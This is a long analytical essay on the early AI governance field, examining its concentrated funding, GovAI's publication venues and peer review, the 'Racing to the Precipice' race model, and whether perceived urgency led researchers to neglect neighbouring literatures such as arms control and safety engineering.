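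These figures suggest that any similar effect in AI governance might be modest, but the comparison is loose. Gnewuch and Ruas put every charity and government agency into one category, so they can't show what happens when a single donor supports most of a small field. Companies that publish at conferences also face the same referees as everyone else, but FHI's institute reports did not.

One could apply their method to AI governance fairly easily by sorting papers by funder and counting the disciplines in each reference list. The most informative cases would be people who changed funders but kept working on the same subject. Dafoe is one, since Open Philanthropy began supporting his work at Yale in 2017, after he had published on technological determinism and great-power politics.

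### Funding since 2021

The early field's main funder now gives much more money. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. This roughly two-year total is about two and a half times that of the 15 grants in the table above. Much of the money has gone to technical safety rather than governance.

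GovAI still depends on the same circle of donors. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a grant of $2.8 million for research and for training newcomers, in addition to the grants up to February 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also granted GovAI $756,000 in 2025, but Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* shows that this money came from Tallinn, including $696,000 in matching funds. Tallinn is a second donor but belongs to the same circle, since he helped to found CSER and was among the people Dafoe thanked in 2018.

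Grants to older institutions can also follow personal trust. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit, and explained that it had been impressed by his earlier work, including at CSET. In a count of recipients, this grant would appear as money for an established policy body, but it also went to someone the funder had already backed with $55 million. RAND used it for a training program in technology policy and a research fund, so people well outside the original network probably benefited.

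Funding has stayed concentrated partly because there were few alternatives. Transformer reported that American federal agencies had little interest in research on aligning AI with human values, so nonprofits turned to donors who already worried about the danger. Staff also keep moving between the organizations involved. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired from AI companies, from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours. Organizations like METR need people who understand AI companies, so they have an obvious reason to recruit from them.

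Coefficient Giving addresses the charge that it chooses like-minded people in its call for AI governance proposals, where it tells applicants that it expects many strong candidates to hold views that differ significantly from those of its staff. It also tells them that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grants will probably improve their chances, suggests some reading, and excludes governance work that is unlikely to have major relevance to catastrophic risks from AI. A specialist in product liability could apply and might well succeed, but would first have to learn to describe the work in the funder's terms, whereas the call does not require longtermist applicants to learn the terms of the liability literature.

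## Where the research was published, and how journals received it

Researchers with secure grants depended less on journal articles than most academics do. Critics often assume that AI governance researchers used this freedom to avoid outside referees by publishing institute reports and forum posts. This describes GovAI's publications fairly well in 2018 but poorly in 2019. The large counts of forum posts mostly cover technical research, so they are weak evidence of how governance researchers published.

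### What GovAI published

The table sorts the 10 main works GovAI listed in its annual report for 2018 and the 13 it listed for 2019. It leaves out op-eds, policy commentary and work that affiliates did elsewhere.

| Venue | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 2 | 2 |
| Refereed conference paper | 0 | 6 |
| Book chapter | 1 | 1 |
| Doctoral thesis | 0 | 1 |
| Institute report | 3 | 3 |
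| Manuscript | 2 | 0 |
| Syllabus, or contribution to a parliamentary study | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

Journals and refereed conferences accepted two of the ten works GovAI listed for 2018 and eight of the 13 it listed for 2019. The two manuscripts on the 2018 list became journal articles in 2019, so they appear on both lists. One was Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", about technologies that would almost certainly devastate civilization unless it changed how it governs itself. The other was a paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe on whether growing investment in a conflict favors attack or defense. In total, GovAI listed 21 different works over the two years, and referees had accepted ten of them by early 2020.

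The four journal articles appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Futures*, *Global Policy* and the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, only the first of which is an AI journal. All six conference papers appeared at the February 2020 meeting of AIES, one of the two main conferences on AI ethics. GovAI told its readers that computer scientists treat conferences as a standard place to publish. But conference referees usually accept or reject a paper after a single round, so they have less power than journal referees to make authors read other work and revise.

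Organizations put their best work in their annual reports, so these counts probably overstate how much of GovAI's writing went through review. They also leave out some research that was never published. GovAI said in 2019 that Garfinkel had written several internal documents on the arguments for AI risk, and that it had shared many of them with Open Philanthropy. Safety engineers and lawyers outside the network had no chance to comment on these documents.

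GovAI had good reasons not to wait for journals. More than 50 news outlets covered its report on malicious uses of AI, and dozens cited Ding's report on China. Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, ranked GovAI's survey of AI experts as the 16th most discussed article of 2017, though GovAI counted the journal version among its 2018 publications. Formal publication could also take years. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn) had a first version in 2016, reached version 4.3 by 2018, and came out as a book chapter in 2020.

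### Forum posts and preprints

Two broader collections cover the community around GovAI. One of them, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, covers research on making transformative AI safe. It contained about 930 items by December 2020. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of traditionally formatted works, such as articles, books and reports, that 17 organizations, including FHI, CSER, CSET and MIRI, had produced since 2016. About 360 of the items were in this category.

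The database also included 358 web items, of which 161 were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum (a more selective offshoot of LessWrong), 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. Riedel and Deibel called their selection of web content "pretty random", so these numbers don't measure the share of the research that appeared on forums.

Riedel and Deibel divided the research into technical safety and "meta safety", which combined governance with forecasting, policy and strategy for deploying AI. They counted 73 technical papers from the 17 organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Most of that drop was in conference papers, while conference papers on meta safety increased. GovAI's six AIES papers may explain part of that increase. Riedel and Deibel suspected that they had missed many papers from 2020, but missing papers alone wouldn't explain why only the technical category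 shrank.

The compilers' rules limit what the database can show about neighboring fields. They excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they weren't worried about transformative AI, which rules out most legal articles on AI liability. They also changed a preprint's date when a journal published it, so the database shows where a paper was published but not how long it circulated without review. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a philosophy paper available since at least 2017, is dated 2020.

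In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analyzed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, or about three posts for every paper. That ratio depends heavily on how they found the papers, so it may not show that the field published mainly on a forum.

The researchers noticed that their collection had suspiciously few recent preprints, so they trained a program to recognize alignment research and ran it on arXiv's main AI section. It picked out 4,621 papers, which would mean preprints outnumber forum posts by more than two to one. But when given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, the program ranked the alignment paper higher only about 75 percent of the time. Either preprints or forum posts could therefore be more numerous, depending on how broadly one defines the field.

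Kirchner and colleagues also sorted the original posts and papers into five clusters by the wording of their titles and abstracts, and labeled one cluster "AI governance". It had 383 items, about 12 percent of the total across clusters, and more of them came from the forum than from arXiv. (The clusters add up to 3,201 items, more than the 2,845 posts and papers, and the paper doesn't explain why.) They chose the label after seeing who wrote the most in the cluster. Its most common words included "alignment", "risk" and "AGI", with "policy" and "governance" further down, so much of it may be about forecasts and strategy rather than institutions.

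Kirchner and colleagues excluded journals and stand-alone institute reports from the clusters, so even a perfect label would have left out most of GovAI's output. They argued that the omission probably caused little bias because authors often announce such reports on the forum. That may be true of technical work, but GovAI listed no forum posts among its main outputs in either year.

These figures show that a fair amount of thinking about AI strategy took place on a forum that outsiders could read but not easily join. According to Transformer, new members of the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. A historian of arms control could read a post there and spot a mistake, but would have to become active in the community before replying on equal terms.

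### How peer review could widen reading

A journal editor first rejects the manuscripts that don't suit the journal, which are often numerous. For each of the rest, the editor looks for two or three referees, often among the authors it cites, people its author suggests, and members of the journal's board. The referees may name work the author missed, and the editor decides which of their requests must be met before acceptance. The author can then read that work and revise the argument, explain why it isn't relevant, or just add a citation.

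Peer review widens an author's reading only if at least one referee knows a literature that the author doesn't, the editor insists that the author address it, and the author does more than add a footnote. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, review would have this effect on one paper in eight.

In a small field, peer review is most likely to fail when the editor chooses referees. An editor who has never heard of AI governance will probably start with the manuscript's references. If those are mostly to work from FHI and MIRI, the editor will invite referees from FHI and MIRI, and the author may get expert comments without hearing about anything new.

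The choice of journal can cause the same problem. Bostrom published an early paper on existential risk in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal with roots in the transhumanist movement, in which he was a leading figure. Its referees could check his reasoning, but they were presumably less likely than disaster researchers to notice if he had overlooked research on disasters. Sotala and Yampolskiy's choice of a physics journal suggests that a journal from a distant field can be just as unhelpful.

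Some of the benefit of writing for a journal can come before any referee sees the paper. Someone writing for the *Journal of Strategic Studies* knows that its readers expect a paper to address certain debates, and will look those debates up to avoid embarrassment. Forum readers also have expectations, but they have already read the same work as the author.

### "Racing to the Precipice", before and after review

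*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early race model from FHI, appeared both as an institute report and in a journal. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

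A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

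Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the teams choose complete safety when they know nothing about capabilities. By the formulas in the report, the chance of disaster rises to 33 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader also cuts safety when it knows a rival is close behind. For some combinations of low enmity and low μ, full openness is safer than private knowledge, but complete ignorance is always safest.

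An arms control specialist would probably have challenged this result. States have often built weapons because they overestimated a rival. In the late 1950s, for example, fear of a nonexistent Soviet missile lead helped drive an American buildup, and better information would have calmed that fear. The model excludes this kind of mistake because every team knows the true range of capabilities and is uncertain only about where each team falls within it. An economist might also have pointed to patent race models, which economists had been building since about 1980.

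The 2013 report has seven references, four of them by researchers at FHI or MIRI. The others are a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good on "ultraintelligent" machines, an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity, and a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on the drives an AI might have. None is about arms races or competition to innovate, though Armstrong and colleagues wrote that their model could apply to other technology races. The two people they thanked for discussions, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both worked at FHI.

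The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), appeared in *AI & Society*, one of the older journals that Brundage thought had never gained a lasting place in the field. Its abstract describes the same model and findings. The clearest change is a new closing sentence, which makes the practical lessons depend on whether the results hold up in more realistic models. A referee from any discipline might have asked for this sensible caution, or the authors might have thought of it themselves.

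The abstracts don't show whether peer review also broadened the references. A longer list would be weak evidence that it did, because much new writing on AI risk had appeared since 2013, including *Superintelligence*. The strongest evidence would be an added work on arms races or patent races that was already available when the report came out. An editor who chose referees from the report's seven references would have found nobody likely to suggest such a work.

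The same comparison would work for Bostrom's vulnerable world paper and for Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper on attack and defense, both of which went from manuscript to journal within about a year. GovAI's survey of American public opinion also exists in two versions, a long report and a refereed conference paper, but conference page limits might shorten a reference list regardless of what the referees wanted.

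### Were journals closed to the field?

Perhaps the early researchers published so much of their work themselves because nobody else would. Krueger's remark that most academics saw people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe" supports this. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as suspicious of them as of someone recruiting for a religion. Krueger also wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers thought its users combined great confidence with little knowledge, because the community had endorsed claims without good evidence.

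Krueger and Saphra both work in machine learning and were talking mainly about alignment. Editors outside that field seem to have been more open. *Futures*, an established journal of futures studies, published "Taking superintelligence seriously", Brundage's (2015) review of *Superintelligence*. He submitted it in September 2014, soon after the book appeared, and it was published online 11 months later, with "existential risk" and "responsible innovation" among its keywords. He was still at Arizona State, and a book review is easier to place than a research article. But three years later the same journal published "Governing Boring Apocalypses", a full article about existential risk.

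Security journals also accepted work from the field. Besides Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, GovAI listed one by Maas in *Contemporary Security Policy* on lessons from nuclear weapons for arms control of military AI. GovAI also hosted security scholars such as Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Robert Trager in 2019, so at least some people in that discipline were willing to talk with AI governance researchers.

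Risk regulation offers a less direct example. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists among its publications "Information Hazards in Biotechnology", which *Risk Analysis*, a leading journal of risk research, put online in 2018. The paper applies to biology a concept that Bostrom had named, knowledge that is dangerous to spread. Its co-authors included Sandberg and Gigi Gronvall, an established biosecurity scholar. The journal was willing to publish work based on an FHI idea, though a paper about AI might have had a harder time.

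These are all acceptances, so they don't show an acceptance rate. Journals keep rejections private, authors rarely announce them, and annual reports list only accepted papers. If GovAI sent ten papers to law reviews in 2018 and all ten were rejected, its annual report would look the same as if it had sent none.

Neither of GovAI's lists contains an article in a law review or in a journal of safety engineering or science and technology studies, while security and general policy journals appear several times. The field's references and grants show a similar pattern. Journals in the missing fields may have been unreceptive, or researchers may not have submitted to them, but Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism shows that at least one such journal had accepted work that addressed its own debates.

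Researchers also had no obvious journal for their work. Jehn and colleagues found that research on global catastrophic risk has no common journal, and AI safety had no refereed conference of its own. An author with a paper on treaties, computer security and extinction had to cut it down to fit one discipline or publish it privately.

### Cause or result?

Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 post, which Transformer reported on, he gave the three answers he tended to hear. Researchers said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

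The answer about colleagues suggests that researchers were already insular before they chose where to publish. People who already have the readers they want gain little from a journal, so they don't reach other readers they may not realize they need. The other two answers are about skill and cost. None of the three mentions rejection, which is some evidence against the idea that closed journals drove people to the forums, though people may say they never tried rather than admit they were rejected.

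These answers came from technical researchers after the early period, so they apply only loosely to governance. Dafoe and Zwetsloot had trained as political scientists and knew how to write for journals. Being busy probably mattered to both groups, and wanting to publish quickly was a common reason to avoid journal review. But machine learning researchers with no interest in existential risk had also largely given up journals for preprints, so some of this apparent insularity may just reflect how computer scientists publish.

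There is better evidence that publication venues can keep a group narrow once it has formed. Transformer also reported that language-processing researchers have complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. They said the newcomers skip the main academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. A referee who knew those methods could have prevented some of this duplication. AI governance researchers could easily repeat existing work on treaties or liability in the same way.

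Where the research was published doesn't explain well how the narrowness began, though. *Superintelligence* had its gaps on safety engineering and law even though Oxford University Press published it, and university presses normally ask outside readers to assess a manuscript. The race model paper, with its short reference list, came out five years before the Alignment Forum opened.

Authors could draw on other fields without publishing in a journal. In 2019 GovAI published Cullen O'Keefe's technical report "Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times" on its own website. The report uses legal theory to examine how to write agreements that would survive the upheaval of advanced AI. Conference papers from the same year include one that uses the history of international institutions to examine whether a single body should govern AI, and another that questions whether AI researchers can borrow computer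 security's rules on disclosing flaws.

GovAI's move toward refereed venues in 2019 is a natural test of whether peer review widened researchers' reading, because GovAI kept its director and main funder while the refereed share of its main works rose from a fifth to about three-fifths. If it did, the refereed papers should cite neighboring fields more than the reports do, even when the authors and subjects are similar. Comparing the two years as a whole would be less reliable, because the core team also grew from five researchers to seven, and the new colleagues could also have widened the team's reading.

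## Urgency in the field's own guidance, and what ethnographers observed

Journal delays matter most to authors who think time is running out. That belief could also have narrowed what early AI governance researchers read, years before they had anything to submit. If they taught one another to skip older literature because advanced AI was close, we should find this in their advice to newcomers, since people tend to explain their norms to those who don't know them yet.

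Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described to Transformer how someone who expects AGI within two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." This is an explicit, easily recognized argument for dropping an activity because of a deadline. The main guidance for newcomers from 2011 to 2022 includes both deadlines and advice about reading, but no author gave the deadline as a reason to read less.

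### Reasons for reading little

Urgency is easy to confuse with two other attitudes, because all of them can produce the same short reference list.

| Attitude | What the person believes | What would make them read more |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The older research would help, but there isn't time | A later deadline, or a good summary |
| Confidence in first principles | Thinking the problem through works at least as well as reading | Seeing their own reasoning fail where specialists succeeded |
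| No relevant literature | Nobody has studied this question | Someone handing them the right book |

More time would lead people to read neighboring fields only if urgency was what had stopped them. Someone who trusts their own reasoning would spend the extra years thinking, and someone who believes those fields contain nothing useful would still see no reason to look. These attitudes also reinforce each other, since a person who expects to find nothing won't spend scarce time looking.

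### The argument for scholarship on LessWrong

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, argued for more reading in a 2011 LessWrong post, *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had named scholarship as one of twelve virtues of rationality, but Muehlhauser thought the forum's users praised it too little. He suspected that most of them had never heard of formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief and choice mathematically, although they constantly discussed its central topics. He also criticized Yudkowsky for a recent post that tried to explain procrastination by introspection instead of starting with the research on it.

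Muehlhauser advised people to find out who had already worked on a serious question outside their expertise, and to catch up on that work, before speaking about it. He suggested Wikipedia and its references as a possible starting point. In one of his examples, a debate about miracles, the scholar Bart Ehrman used an argument of David Hume's, and his opponent answered with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Ehrman had no reply, though philosophers had spent two decades using the theorem to discuss Hume's argument.

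Muehlhauser's main reason for reading was that people who know the current debate don't waste time on ideas that others have already refuted. On this view, a short deadline is a reason to read more.

Some of the replies help explain why people read little. One user objected that thorough scholarship takes so long that communities like LessWrong might not exist if everyone had to reach a minimum standard in every subject. This objection is about how slowly people read, so it would apply just as well if AI were a century away.

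Other users doubted the reading was worth much. One argued that LessWrong could get ahead of the experts only if it had new intellectual methods or if a whole field was badly confused, and thought it was probably hubristic to assume a field was that confused. Another replied that lots of fields are, possibly every field without regular empirical tests like those in engineering. Muehlhauser agreed with a user who called 99.9 percent of philosophy worthless, though he then listed philosophers he admired.

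Distrust of untested fields doesn't fit the gaps in early AI governance research very well. By that standard, safety engineering deserved attention and arms control mostly didn't, since nobody can test ideas about nuclear war by experiment. Dafoe and his colleagues did roughly the opposite. Such distrust fits the neglect of science and technology studies better, but Dafoe had a more specific objection to that discipline.

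In a later post, Muehlhauser complained that LessWrong's users rarely cited academic work on the forum's main topics. A commenter replied that studying a literature, citing it and rebutting it are separate activities. The commenter considered citing "mostly a signaling issue", so an author who could persuade readers without it might reasonably not bother. Someone else pointed out that citations let readers check an argument without searching for the literature. If many writers shared the first commenter's view, reference lists understate how much they had read, as Dafoe's seem to do for nuclear diplomacy.

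Another argument was that working things out for yourself is good training. One user recalled a Yudkowsky story in which a character complains that students are handed scientific answers, so they never learn to work through a real controversy. Someone persuaded by this might delay reading on purpose, even if they had plenty of time.

Most LessWrong users in 2011 never worked on AI governance, so these comments show attitudes that were circulating at the time, but not what FHI taught its recruits.

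### What people concluded from the deadline

Guidance specific to AI governance began to appear in 2017, and much of it was urgent in tone. In his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours, Brundage gave three reasons to hurry: solutions might take a long time to put in place, some questions would be easier to settle before people's views and interests hardened, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance.

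Brundage still told newcomers to read broadly, since crucial insights might lie in disciplines he hadn't mentioned, and to become familiar with many disciplines and expert in at least one. Those he did mention included political science, law, economics, psychology, security studies, and science and technology studies. He noted that political scientists had already studied nuclear arms races well, and he linked to university syllabi on science policy and on fairness in machine learning. Safety engineering was missing, as it was from his dissertation.

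Two other parts of the guide probably steered readers toward the existing community. The only book Brundage marked as essential for long-term AI policy was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also urged readers to talk to people already working on AI policy, because they hadn't published much of their analysis. This was sensible advice, since the field's best arguments were in unpublished drafts, but a newcomer who followed it would learn more about FHI's thinking than about anyone else's.

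The abstract for Dafoe's January 2018 talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), says that work on AI governance "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". The next sentence says that solutions are needed by an unknown but "plausibly impending" deadline. Here urgency is, if anything, a reason to bring in more disciplines, because a problem with little time left needs as much expertise as possible.

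Dafoe was speaking at a center for security studies, so he had an obvious reason to tell his audience that their expertise mattered. The abstract of his research agenda, published seven months later, repeats much of the wording from the Stanford talk but omits both of these sentences. He wrote the agenda for people who already cared about extreme risks, and they perhaps needed less persuading than the Stanford audience about the subject's urgency and more about the social science.

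Dafoe illustrated the agenda's urgency by imagining that, in a year's time, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push of six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, hacking or military strategy. Governance researchers would then have 18 months to three years from the time he was writing. Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and all the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

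In the preface, Dafoe wrote that getting up to speed "can still require several months", as opposed to years in a mature field. He meant this as a warning, as the word "still" suggests, though in light of this scenario it can look like permission to skip the libraries. The remark comes under the heading "Not sufficient", where he told readers not to expect one document to prepare them. He attributed the shorter time to the field's newness and did not mention a deadline.

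Several months is a plausible estimate for getting up to speed only if that means reading what people in the new field had written. Nobody could learn arms control, safety engineering and product liability in that time. The estimate therefore seems to rest on the assumption that the relevant literature was small, which is closer to the "no relevant literature" explanation than to the urgency explanation.

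Going by the forecasts, most researchers also had time to read. In the Stanford abstract, Dafoe cited experts who expected superhuman abilities in strategic areas within four decades. A year spent studying arms control would take up 2.5 percent of 40 years, or 5 percent of 20. A researcher could reply that the early scenarios deserve the most attention because the world would be least prepared for them, and so plan as if only a few years were left. Some people in the field probably thought this way, but the guidance contains no advice to newcomers to choose their reading on that basis.

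### Haste for a few, patience for most

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which Carrick Flynn posted in September 2017, comes closest of any document to combining urgency with neglect of other fields. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy program. He warned that there might be a very narrow window in which the world would need "a massive, sophisticated mobilization of altruistic talent".

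Flynn advised most readers to wait and prepare. Researchers first had to work out the right strategy, and he reported a wide consensus that, apart from a few safe recommendations, proposing concrete policies too early could do harm. An arms race, for example, is much easier to start than to stop. He advised people to go to graduate school, take internships and work toward influential positions so that they could act once the direction was clear. He recommended law, politics, international relations and the quantitative social sciences.

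Later advice was similar. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, career guidance posted in November 2021, recommended graduate study in machine learning at a leading university as the first choice. Failing that, it suggested law school at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, and strategic studies for people who wanted to put policy into practice. It also advised readers to spend their first few years studying the issues, doing research and meeting people rather than pushing for a specific proposal. An American law degree takes three years, so this advice did not assume that people had no time to read.

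In a reply to Flynn's post, someone who described having an inside view of Washington objected to this patience, arguing that waiting also has drawbacks because less careful people would get their policies adopted first. China had already published a national AI strategy. The commenter wanted the field to make recommendations sooner, but didn't suggest that it should read less.

Another commenter did think that urgency could harm the research. This person borrowed the comedian John Cleese's distinction between an "open" state of mind, which is good for producing ideas, and a "closed" one, which is good for completing well-defined tasks. The commenter warned that Flynn's message that every second counts would tend to put people in the closed state. This is a guess about psychology, but if it is right, urgency could narrow people's thinking even if nobody recommended thinking narrowly.

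A norm can also spread by example. Flynn told readers to "read all the things" and linked to a long reading list that Matthijs Maas had mostly compiled. In an endnote, Flynn admitted that he had helped a little with the list but had read only a tiny fraction of it, and he didn't say why. Anyone hired at FHI would have noticed what colleagues actually read, which written guidance can't show.

### Working from first principles

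Flynn most wanted "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post. It meant sorting out ideas and questions in an area that didn't yet have agreed concepts, questions or methods. Ben Garfinkel of FHI gave the example of how AI might progress. It might improve steadily, as machinery did during the industrial revolution, or jump suddenly from roughly its 2017 level to being better than people at nearly everything. A good classification of the possibilities would let researchers say that a policy helps in some scenarios but not in others. At the time, people who disagreed about how AI would progress found it hard even to explain their views to each other.

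Flynn believed that talent for this work was rare and not strongly related to other talents or expertise. The only good sign of it he knew was having done the work well before, and his model was Bostrom. When asked which existing disciplines came closest, he said it was most like very good analytic philosophy, and added Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics. Schelling helped found arms control theory, but Flynn cited him as an example of a way of thinking, not as someone whose findings a newcomer should learn.

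Flynn also wrote that the field's questions "exist well outside of most existing research paradigms". This is plausible for Garfinkel's question about scenarios. But Flynn's list of such questions included how to calm arms races, how to prevent war between great powers, and how to organize research and development safely. Scholars of arms control and safety engineering had worked on closely related questions for decades. Advanced AI might change the answers, but researchers would need to know the existing answers to judge whether it does.

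His argument against relying on them was that AI seemed to break the usual rules of thumb. Thoughtful people had given him "minimally plausible" arguments that government regulation, antitrust law and openness might be harmful, and that more surveillance and weaker computer security might help. They were exploring possibilities, and he stressed that nobody held these views strongly. Still, if the usual lessons might be reversed, a regulator's experience is a less reliable guide, which is a reason for not borrowing from other fields that is separate from haste or ignorance.

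Flynn said the field also needed people who knew about Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, law or quantitative social science, or who had worked at a high level in government. But he ranked disentanglement first and expected the specialists' questions to become clearer once someone had done it. In that order of work, people could define the questions without knowing the neighboring literature, and the specialists who knew it would join afterward.

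Two readers objected to this at the time. One, who had experience with the medical establishment, predicted that ten smart effective altruists asked for a neat set of hypotheses about it would "hallucinate some nonsense" that anyone with years in the field could refute within minutes. This reader argued that AI strategy also depends on complicated institutions such as governments and companies, so it might need people who had worked in them more than it needed clear thinkers. The other asked why effective altruists were trying to discover AI strategy themselves when professors hold office hours and already have expertise that would take newcomers years to acquire.

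Both objections are about first-principles reasoning, and having more time would not resolve either one. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed, so it shows what FHI's recruiter thought in 2017, not a settled doctrine.

An appendix to Brundage's guide contains similar advice from Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. He suggested that smart, self-directed people test themselves by spending 50 to 500 hours (about one to 12 weeks of full-time work) on an AI strategy question. He thought someone working independently could plausibly make progress because the field was "not very developed yet". He also told them to talk to as many people as possible who thought deeply about these issues, but he did not suggest in his answers that they start with a literature review.

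### Writing before reading

In *Learning By Writing*, published in February 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, described a research method that gives reading a smaller role than usual. He recommended starting with one to three of the most prominent works on each side of a question, then writing down and defending an "incredibly premature" hypothesis. The researcher then looks for its weakest points, reads whatever seems most likely to change the conclusion, and revises or reverses the hypothesis. The researcher repeats this many times before asking experts and the public for criticism.

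Karnofsky's example was the claim that human life has steadily improved throughout history. He began with two books that defend the claim, then looked for their critics. He first wrote down the hypothesis that life had always been improving, but soon tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had important things right and farming ruined them. By the end he thought both views were wrong, and had written detailed articles on violence and gender relations in early societies.

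His reasons were focus and memory. A big question divides into so many smaller ones that someone who tried to understand both sides of each "could be reading forever", and he found that he remembered more when he read to test a written claim. He didn't mention AI deadlines. The method isn't fast either. He called it exhausting and said he could never predict when a project would end.

How well this method finds research in neighboring fields depends on how the researcher phrases the question. Asking how states have checked each other's weapons leads to arms control scholars almost at once. But a researcher who asks whether a race to superintelligence would be dangerous will probably start with Bostrom and his critics, and will find models of patent races only if a weakness in the first draft happens to lead there. Experts could point out the missing research later, if the author knows which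 experts to ask.

The post came too late to have shaped the early field, though it may describe habits Karnofsky already had. People also don't always adopt methods they admire. In a later review on LessWrong, one reader of the post said they had vaguely meant to try the technique for two years without doing so.

### Muehlhauser's advice ten years later

In a July 2021 post, Muehlhauser, by then a grantmaker, again advised people to read widely. He told longtermists who wanted to work on the field's basic strategic questions to begin by studying many relevant topics, discussing them with experienced researchers, and working in a government or a leading AI laboratory. He recommended learning about security studies and how other high-stakes industries use "defense in depth".

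Defense in depth means placing several safeguards one behind another, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If each of three safeguards fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But if a single power cut can disable all three, their failures aren't independent, and the second and third add no protection against a power cut.

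Muehlhauser supported this recommendation with a footnote citing more than 40 works. He traced the idea from military strategy to nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aviation, spacecraft, computer security, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, mines, oil rigs, surgery and firefighting. He then sketched 17 possible layers for AI projects, including secure hardware to prevent model theft, a lock like those on nuclear weapons to keep a stolen model from being used, background checks on staff, rules for whistleblowers, and plans for when to ask a government for help.

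Muehlhauser sent people to read about chemical plants, which is strong evidence against the idea that the field's leading figures saw nothing to learn from safety engineering or thought they had no time to learn it. He did so even though he thought the period of most important decisions might be only four years away. If it came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060. But he cited neither Leveson nor Perrow, whose warning about extra safeguards applies directly to defense in depth.

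The footnote is weaker evidence about what other people read. It appeared at the end of the early period, in a forum post by a man who had been recommending scholarship for a decade. If most of the field had already been reading this literature, he would have had less reason to assemble a long introduction to it.

A commenter with experience of government policy thought the field was missing basic planning methods, a more fundamental gap than a missing literature. Muehlhauser had written that the field lacked clarity about intermediate goals and that research on them was very hard. This surprised the commenter, because people who plan for the long term in forestry, technology policy or risk management have standard methods for such problems. They list plausible goals, look for agreement on short-term and medium-term visions, map out possible futures, identify the assumptions a plan depends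 on, and rehearse decisions in tabletop exercises. The commenter had seen very little of this in longtermist work, and people at several of the field's organizations had said that nobody was doing this kind of policy research.

The commenter also claimed to have made progress fairly easily. One goal was for the people in charge of AI policy to be well equipped to make good decisions when it mattered. That goal led the commenter to some practical proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems.

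Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work privately over the years, but that it had rarely convinced anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Researchers didn't agree that making governments generally smarter about AI was a worthwhile goal, partly because some thought it wouldn't matter much. If he was right, people had already tried these methods but hadn't settled their disputes about how AI would develop, which a tabletop exercise probably can't do.

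Outsiders could not check this because the work was private. Brundage's scenario workshop shows that the field made some use of the methods, but a forestry planner who could have improved the private exercises never saw them. Neither side of the exchange blamed a lack of time.

### An ethnography of AI safety

Ethnographers can observe what people in a field do, beyond what its guidance recommends. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, is a study of how social, intellectual and organizational practices build the wider AI safety community and hold it together. It was published in *First Monday* in April 2024. An epistemic culture is, roughly, the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

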